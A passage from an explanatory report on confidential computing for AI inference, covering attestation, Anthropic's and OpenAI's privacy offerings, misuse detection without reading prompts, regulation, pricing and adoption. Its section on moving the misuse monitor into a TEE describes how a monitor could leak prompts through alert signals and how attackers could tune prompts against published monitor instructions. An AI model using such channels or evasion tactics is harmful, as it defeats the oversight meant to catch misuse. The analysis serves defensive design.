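- **Customer-managed encryption keys.** The customer controls the keys for that record.
- **Fully automated review.** Anthropic's programs search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, and no Anthropic employee reviews it.

Each control is optional, so a customer cannot tell from the name EFS alone what protection it has. A company that switches on only the storage has not excluded human review. Even the fully automated version may have exceptions, since one of the customer groups quoted in the announcement says that its members helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". A buyer should ask for those conditions in writing.

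EFS keeps the stored record in customers' own accounts, so their audit logs can show each time Anthropic's programs open it. The announcement doesn't describe any attestation of the servers that run the model or the monitoring, so customers can't verify what happens to a prompt there. Wells Fargo describes this division accurately in its endorsement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

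Anthropic does not charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), but customers pay their cloud company for storage and data transfer. Anthropic is introducing EFS in phases and checks each applicant's eligibility, according to its sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. Until EFS is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, offers Model Vault, an environment dedicated to a single customer. Its dedicated machines keep other customers out, but Cohere still operates them. A customer who also wants protection from Cohere should ask whether the environment runs in a TEE and whether the customer can obtain the attestation evidence. If Cohere can supply neither, the customer is relying on a contract and Cohere's access controls.

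### Specialist services and the software that checks them

Tinfoil, NEAR AI and Phala run open-weight models in TEEs. Anyone can download these models' weights, so the companies don't need to protect them and can publish nearly all their code. As Miller explains, they use the TEE partly to prove that they keep their ZDR promise. If the published code contains no way to store a prompt, and the attestation matches that code, the customer no longer has to take the provider's word. A bug in the code can still let an attacker in, as happened at NEAR AI.

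NEAR AI supplies attestation reports from the processor and the GPU, which customers can compare with its public configuration files. Phala passes requests to models on its own machines and on those of other confidential providers, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI. According to Phala's *Private Inference*, a client on every route receives an attestation report for Phala's gateway, a signed receipt, and a reference to the attested session with the machine that ran the model.

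On Phala's own machines, a request makes two hops. The client connects to the gateway, whose attestation report contains the encryption key for that connection. The gateway then connects to the confidential VM that runs the model, and the VM's attestation report contains a second key. A client that checks only the gateway's report relies on the gateway's software to check the VM. To verify the whole route, the client has to check both reports.

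An ordinary client library confirms that it has reached the right web address but does not ask for attestation evidence. These services accept requests in the format that OpenAI uses, so a developer can keep the library in an existing program and switch to them by changing a web address and an access key. Chutes, another provider, advertises this compatibility because it makes adoption easier.

Chutes says openly that end-to-end encryption is a stricter option on eligible TEE machines, not its default. With this option, the prompt stays on the customer's device until the client has verified the TEE. Tinfoil provides client libraries that check the server's attestation before sending a request. Juraj Bednar, a volunteer reviewer of Venice, built a small program that encrypts requests to Venice on the user's own computer before sending them.

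The simplest way for a developer to test whether a client checks the service's measurement is to change the expected measurement in the client's settings to a wrong value and send a harmless prompt. If the client still gets an answer, it is not comparing measurements. If the client has no such setting, the developer should assume that it does not check unless the provider shows otherwise.

### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

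AI companies watch for customers who use their models to plan cyberattacks or develop weapons. Traditionally, a program flags suspicious prompts and an employee reads them. If a provider cannot read prompts, its employees cannot review the flagged ones, so the confidentiality that protects legitimate customers also protects those who misuse the models.

The easiest substitute is a program that checks each prompt and answer immediately, without storing either. OpenAI already does this for zero data retention (ZDR) customers. It works for a plain request for a weapon design, but not for a plan spread over several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security engineer could ask either question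 for legitimate reasons.

Anthropic adds that a thief who steals a customer's access credentials can use the model in the customer's name, and that monitoring may detect this only through changes in the account's behaviour over time. Both companies therefore want to compare requests across weeks and accounts.

In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed on whether detecting abuse requires keeping customers' data. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that it expected its 30-day retention rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but considered the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. OpenAI said it could detect such patterns without keeping its customers' data. According to Sanchit Vir Gogia, a Greyhound Research analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the companies differed on who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted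 enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert.

A month later, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position with EFS. In the meantime, it granted zero data retention (ZDR) to eligible customers, and so accepted for them the gap in detection that it had said was essential to close.

Both designs keep a record because, as Gogia observes, no system can detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something. A customer with "zero data retention" may therefore still have weeks of its prompts in storage, although the provider does not hold them. That record needs protection from intruders and the customer's own staff, and a court could order the customer to produce it.

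### Moving the monitor into the TEE

The announcements of Private Safety Processing and EFS do not say that customers can attest the monitoring program. Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues for combining the two technologies. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, rejects the assumption that safety requires broad access to users' data, and proposes encryption, confidential computing and attestation as ways to have both. A service built on that idea could work like this:

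1. The client checks the attestation, which covers the monitoring program as well as the inference server, and sends an encrypted prompt.
2. The TEE decrypts the prompt. The model writes an answer, and the monitor examines both and can block the answer.
3. The TEE encrypts a record of the exchange with the customer's key and stores it in the customer's account.
4. At intervals, the monitor fetches recent records into the TEE, decrypts them and looks for patterns.
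5. If it finds one, it sends the full alert to the customer and a short signal to the provider.
6. The provider decides from the signal whether to limit or close the account. A customer who objects can choose to hand over the relevant prompts.

The signal in step 5 is the only content-related information that reaches the provider. In OpenAI's system, it consists of a category and a severity level. If there were ten categories and four severity levels, the monitor could send 40 different signals, each carrying at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. One signal reveals very little about a prompt. But a malicious monitor could use the signals as a code. By sending one with each of a thousand requests, it could leak about 660 bytes, or roughly a hundred words. The attested program should therefore also limit how often it can send a signal.

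Even an honest monitor can reveal too much if its categories are too specific. A category such as "attempts to develop a cyberattack" reveals little about a company's business, but "discusses an unannounced merger" would let the provider use the monitor to search prompts for business secrets. A government could demand a category for political speech. Customers can detect such a change only if the measurement includes the category definitions and the monitor's instructions.

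But if the provider published those instructions, attackers could study them and test their prompts against a copy until nothing triggers an alert. The provider could instead publish only a hash and let an auditor read the instructions, as with secret source code.

People who put safety first have further objections. Anthropic says that a human reviewer adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. With automated review, the provider must either act on just a category and a severity or leave the matter to the customer. Leaving it to the customer works if the culprit is a thief or a dishonest employee, but if the customer is the attacker, the detailed alert goes to the attacker. An attacker who spreads the work over several companies' accounts is also harder to catch, because each company holds a separate record under its own key and the provider would have to connect the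 cases from the signals alone.

The main privacy objection is that customers can't confirm how the monitor behaves. Gogia considers the architecture feasible and verification the hard part. He adds that the arrangement moves the work of investigating incidents from the provider to the customer, which suits a large bank better than a small clinic without a security team. A law firm appealing a wrongful restriction of its OpenAI account may also have to choose between losing access and showing OpenAI a client's confidential documents.

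Monitoring matters less for the specialist services, since anyone barred from one can download the same open-weight model and run it elsewhere. Phala lists an "uncensored" version of one model. For closed models, monitoring can happen only at the provider. Customers negotiating for Private Inference or EFS should therefore expect some form of it, and ask who can add a category, who receives each alert, and whether they would learn of a change before sending the next prompt.

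## Why companies invest in confidential computing, and what holds it back

Chip makers, cloud companies and AI companies hope that confidential computing will win over customers who keep their most sensitive data away from AI services. Several large customers restricted their use of AI in 2026, but according to press reports they turned to stricter contract demands, internal bans or models of their own. None is reported to have asked for a TEE. Regulators also mostly leave the choice of technology open.

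### What each group stands to gain

NVIDIA began researching protected GPUs around 2019 because one customer asked for them, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, where elsiejang1 reports hearing this at an industry workshop in October 2025. The company now has a larger commercial reason to invest in them. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* argues that regulated companies keep their data on their own premises while the strongest models run in the cloud, so "AI models must come to data." A bank that runs such a model in its own building needs its own GPUs, so NVIDIA can sell hardware to customers who would otherwise share a cloud company's machines or not use the model at all.

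Confidential computing also makes it harder for customers to switch chip manufacturers. A key-release policy refers to one manufacturer's certificates, firmware versions and reference measurements, so a company that switches has to rewrite and retest those parts. Software that accepts evidence from several manufacturers' chips, such as Trustee, reduces this work.

Cloud companies want as customers the banks, hospitals and governments that still run their own data centres. Confidential computing helps answer the objection that the operator can see everything, but cloud companies have other answers. Amazon vouches for its Nitro system. Microsoft has used customers' worries about AI companies to promote isolated cloud environments and its own AI products, according to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026). Google seems to have waited for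 customers to ask. At the October 2025 workshop, its representative told elsiejang1 that the company might add a confidential TPU to its roadmap if demand grew, and Google announced one 13 months later.

AI companies want more business customers, and OpenAI says its enterprise business is now overtaking its consumer business. When Sam Altman announced the Private Inference test, he said stronger privacy would make frontier AI "useful for a lot more work", as Faisal reports. A law firm that uses a model only for marketing text might also use it for contracts if it could verify who sees them.

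AI companies also want to run their models in places they don't control. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan promotes exports of complete AI systems, including chips and models, to allied countries. elsiejang1 points out that the weights would then sit in data centres where local employees or governments might try to take them. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

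Smaller companies can rarely match the largest models, so some compete on privacy. The Canadian company Cohere launched an encrypted version of its Model Vault on 16 September 2026, the day it signed a merger agreement with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, described the combined company's AI as "powerful enough to compete, but secure and governable enough to trust" (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). A company that sells privacy depends heavily on its reputation, as Phala found when it lost most of its traffic after OpenRouter removed it.

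### What customers asked for in 2026

The dispute over data retention began in June with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models. The company could keep flagged exchanges for up to two years, according to CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*. The change mattered most to customers who had arranged zero data retention. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the new terms.

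In September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large companies had begun to demand new guarantees or cut back their use. The table gives the three cases as Reuters summarised them, with an assessment in the last column of what confidential computing could have contributed.

| Company | Reported response | What an attested TEE could add |
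|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Demanded an irrevocable ZDR guarantee before offering Anthropic's models through its software | Proof that the running program cannot store prompts |
| Nvidia | Limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models internally | Protection for prompts, but no control over the supplier's future terms |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work | Protection for prompts, unless misuse monitoring sends them to a reviewer |

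The report relies on unnamed sources, and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. If it is accurate, Nvidia chose to run its own model for work involving its secrets, even though it makes the GPUs that most confidential AI services use. Haslam (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, writes that some large users also require air-gapped servers, which have no connection to outside networks.

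In a separate dispute, OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If the mathematician's sessions had run in an attested program with no way to store or export data, OpenAI could have ruled this out, so this case is a better argument for attestation than the retention dispute. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees, but customers cannot check this.

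Several privacy products appeared within weeks of the September report, but their suppliers must have started work earlier. OpenAI had previewed Private Safety Processing in August. Cohere launched its encrypted vault two days after the report, and the storage software company VAST Data released its own product six days later. The launches are therefore better evidence that suppliers expected demand than that customers had placed orders.

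Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) offers more direct evidence of what large customers will accept. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, and that it spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemic. The customers wanted to store the records in their existing cloud accounts and have their own staff review any alerts. Letting another company hold their data would have meant notifying their own customers and changing contracts. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief at Wells Fargo, said his industry needed these safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic chose which endorsements to publish, but some of the world's most heavily regulated companies still backed a design whose announcement does not mention attestation.

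### What the rules require

Sellers often present regulation as a reason to buy confidential computing, though none of the rules in the table requires it. NVIDIA cites the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and AI Act. Cohere explains how its encrypted vault supports compliance with GDPR, the US health privacy law (HIPAA) and a voluntary audit standard (SOC 2).

| Rule | What it asks for | Role of confidential computing |
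|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Security appropriate to the risk, with encryption as one example | Useful |
| HIPAA | Safeguards for health records, and a contract with any company that handles them for a provider | Useful, but does not replace the contract |
| DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance | A policy on encrypting data in use where necessary, or a protected environment or equivalent measures | Useful, and the closest match |
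| EU AI Act | Cybersecurity for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Useful |
| SecNumCloud, section 19.6 | Protection from non-European law | Not sufficient alone, according to ANSSI |
| US CLOUD Act | American providers must hand over data they control when lawfully ordered to, wherever it is stored | Useful to foreign customers if the provider cannot obtain the keys |
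| US programme for AI exports | Proposals that include security measures for models | Useful |

DORA's technical standards come closest to requiring confidential computing because they mention data in use, which most security rules leave out. A bank can still comply by using a separate, protected environment without special hardware. A European bank that sends customer records to a rented GPU should therefore record why it chose a TEE or how its alternative gives equivalent protection.

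HIPAA requires a clinic that buys confidential inference to sign a business associate agreement with the cloud company. US government guidance says that the company needs this agreement even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key. OpenAI offers one to healthcare customers, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, and Anthropic offers one for certain configurations.

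Rules about foreign access are harder to satisfy. OpenAI lets eligible customers store data in any of ten countries or regions and process it on GPUs in the United States or Europe. This determines where the data is, but a court can still order an American company to produce data it controls abroad. A TEE helps only if the company can't obtain the keys.

Official guidance has also lagged behind the hardware. elsiejang1 notes that the US standards agency NIST last updated its guidance on confidential computing in February 2023, five months before the first protected GPUs shipped. As of early 2026, NIST's hardware security series did not cover accelerators. An exporter therefore has no NIST benchmark for showing that the GPUs in a foreign data centre protect model weights, and a regulator who wanted to require that protection would have to write one.

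### Who pays

When the encrypted vault launched, one of Cohere's directors told Kerner that the company added no charge for confidential computing "as of today". During the beta, Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* said that the encrypted vault was priced separately from the standard one. Cohere may have dropped a planned surcharge, or the two versions may have separate price lists with the same prices. A customer with a long contract should ask Cohere to fix the price in writing.

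Confidential mode can raise a customer's bill even without a surcharge, because Cohere bills both versions per GPU-hour. If confidential mode slows a fully used vault by 10 percent, the same work takes 11 percent more GPU-hours, and the customer pays for them. A service that charges per token at an unchanged price would have to absorb this cost itself. The price of a completed job is therefore a better basis for comparing offers than the hourly rate.

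A provider that charges per token may still gain by offering confidential computing without charging extra. Suppose a customer buys $100 of tokens that cost the provider $50 to produce, and confidential mode reduces throughput by 10 percent. The cost rises to $55.56, so the provider earns $5.56 less from an existing customer who switches. A new customer of the same size who came only for the protection adds $44.44 in profit, enough to offset eight who switch. The figures are invented and leave out engineering costs, but they show why a provider with healthy margins might not charge extra.

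OpenAI had not announced a price for Private Inference when testing began, and according to Faisal it was still adding hardware for a wider release. Until it has enough, customers may have to wait, as they already do for Google Cloud's confidential H100.

Engineering costs are largely fixed, which favours large companies. A provider has to maintain reproducible images, attestation software and key services, and pay for audits, however many customers it has. Meta could afford two long professional reviews of WhatsApp's service, while smaller providers have relied mostly on volunteer reviewers.

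Anthropic earns nothing directly from EFS, but the storage fees that customers pay go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which helped to develop it.

### Selling a model to run on the customer's hardware

VAST Data launched DataEnclave on 22 September 2026 and hopes to earn money by protecting both customers' data and developers' model weights. The company wants to break a deadlock described in its *Confidential AI*, in which regulated companies won't send their data to the cloud and model developers won't put their weights on machines they don't control. If neither gives way, the developer loses a sale and the customer has to use a weaker model.

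DataEnclave runs the model in a TEE that covers the processor and NVIDIA GPUs. According to *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads* (Gillin, 2026), the customer and the developer each keep their own encryption keys, and the system decrypts the data or the weights only after attestation succeeds. For attestation, customers can use the open-source Trustee software or a service from the security company Fortanix. The system also logs each attestation and key release, so both sides have a record of which workloads ran and under which policies.

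VAST also promises to protect a model with two owners. A bank might fine-tune a developer's base model on its own loan decisions. The developer owns the base weights and the bank owns the fine-tuned ones, which may reveal something about the bank's business. Both sets must be readable in the same TEE while the model runs, so both companies must trust the program that loads them. If the developer supplied that program and the bank could not inspect it, the program could copy the bank's weights into the model's answers or logs.

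DataEnclave's main customers are also best placed to attack it, because a bank that hosts the model can open the server and fit an interposer. The protection should stop a bank employee from copying the weights over the network, but it is much weaker against a bank, or a government with power over the bank, that sets out to steal them. A developer therefore still needs a contract with penalties, and independent guards for its most valuable models.

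DataEnclave can also run in air-gapped sites. This makes the bank's data safer, because a malicious program has no network connection through which to send it out. But the developer can no longer see whether anyone is misusing the model. The developer also has to deliver revocation lists and new reference measurements by hand, so the site may accept flawed firmware for longer.

DataEnclave's first model and software partners include Cohere, the speech company Deepgram and the video company TwelveLabs. Gillin does not name OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as partners. Their absence may only reflect the product's early stage, but the developers with the most valuable weights also have the most to lose from a single theft. A developer considering DataEnclave should ask which GPU the system uses, because VAST says that DataEnclave encrypts GPU memory, but NVIDIA's documentation does not make clear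 whether the B200 does.

### How many companies use it

The most optimistic figures come from the industry. The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members include the main chip makers and cloud companies, commissioned the research firm IDC to survey more than 600 IT leaders for *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (2025). The survey found that 75 percent of organisations were adopting confidential computing, but only 18 percent had it in production, while the other 57 percent were piloting or testing it. These figures cover confidential computing in general, so they could include organisations that use it to protect a payment database rather than to run a language model.

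In 2021 the consultancy Everest Group, also commissioned by the consortium, predicted that the market could reach $54 billion in 2026 in the best case, with growth of 90 to 95 percent a year. The worst case assumed growth of 40 to 45 percent, which would make the market only a fifth to a quarter as large by 2026. Cloud companies and chip makers don't report revenue from confidential computing separately, so outsiders cannot tell which case was closer. Buyers should be cautious about new forecasts too, especially those funded by sellers.

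On the OpenRouter marketplace, however, TEE providers carry at most 0.5 percent of the roughly 25 trillion tokens processed each day, according to Miller. That is at most 125 billion tokens a day.

OpenRouter's figure probably understates total use. It leaves out Apple's, Google's and WhatsApp's services, companies that run their own models in rented confidential VMs, and customers who connect to a provider directly. People who want their prompts to be readable only inside the TEE also have a reason to avoid an intermediary that normally receives them in readable form. Still, the figure shows that few developers choose a TEE when they can choose among many providers in one place. The survey and OpenRouter's figure are compatible if many large organisations are testing the technology but few have moved much of their AI work to it.

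### What holds it back

The largest AI companies use several kinds of chip, and only some have a confidential mode. Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's GPUs. OpenAI has made deals with AMD and Broadcom, and in August 2026 it published the first test results for its own inference chip (*Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*). Companies choose such chips to get more computing from each dollar and kilowatt. If a confidential service can run only on certain NVIDIA machines, the provider can't move its traffic to whichever chips are cheapest or idle.

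Mixed hardware also limits how well confidential computing protects model weights. As elsiejang1 observes, weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. If an AI company protects its weights on NVIDIA GPUs but also loads them on unprotected machines, it mainly gives thieves a reason to attack those machines instead. But each customer's prompt goes to only one machine, so a provider can sell private inference on part of its fleet long before it can protect its weights everywhere.

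Operators also find faults harder to diagnose, partly because the GPU's performance counters are off and partly because engineers can't look at customers' requests. If a law firm reports that the model gives nonsense answers about one contract, the provider's engineers have to reproduce the fault on a test machine, using a made-up document or one that the firm agrees to share. The benchmarks described earlier also show how much tuning a workload can need after it moves into a protected environment. NVIDIA's claim that any workload can make this move "in minutes" covers only starting the program.

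Customers often don't check the attestation evidence they pay for. In IDC's survey, 84 percent named validating attestation as a challenge, more than named any other. Providers try to remove this difficulty by doing more of the verification themselves. Cohere supplies a proxy that verifies attestation for the customer, and it has registered the approved measurements with Intel's verification service. It says every request returns an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. Cohere also plans to publish the software that serves its models. Until it does, auditors can confirm that the measurement hasn't changed but can't tell what the measured program does.

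Many customers have simpler options than confidential computing. A contract may satisfy their regulator, or they can run a model on their own servers, which keeps prompts away from every supplier. Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview* is aimed at customers who want the privacy of their own servers without running them. A company that already employs people to run GPUs and finds an open-weight model good enough has less reason to pay for such a service. Confidential computing is most useful to customers who need a closed model or lack the staff to run an open one, and whose data is too sensitive to protect by contract alone.

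### Trust in a few manufacturers

Confidential computing replaces trust in the machine's operator with trust in the companies that make and certify its chips. For large AI models, those companies are NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD. Cohere's encrypted vault, for instance, uses Intel or AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and relies on Intel's service to verify the result.

This arrangement still reduces risk. On an ordinary server, the operator can read a customer's prompts without anyone's help. With confidential computing, leaving aside physical attacks and software flaws, the operator also needs the manufacturer's cooperation, because it can't sign a false report without a manufacturer's key. The manufacturer can certify a false machine, but it needs someone to redirect the customer's traffic there. The customer loses this protection if one company fills both roles, as Amazon does with Nitro.

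The danger is that so many customers depend on the same few chip manufacturers. An operator's mistake exposes that operator's customers, but a flaw in a processor family can affect every data centre that uses it, and the manufacturer decides whether to repair it. AMD, for example, declined to act on the flaw that exposes the attestation secrets in its Milan chips. A customer who disagrees can refuse the chip, but may have only one other manufacturer to choose from.

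The split also offers less protection from governments. The chip makers Intel, AMD and NVIDIA and the cloud operators Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all American, so a European hospital that uses a TEE to guard against American legal orders relies on companies that are subject to American courts. Nobody has reported an order that forced a chip maker to sign false evidence, and such an order would put the company's sales abroad at risk. A hospital that considers this a serious threat would do better to run an open-weight model on its own servers, where the privacy of its records wouldn't depend on an outside company's attestation key.
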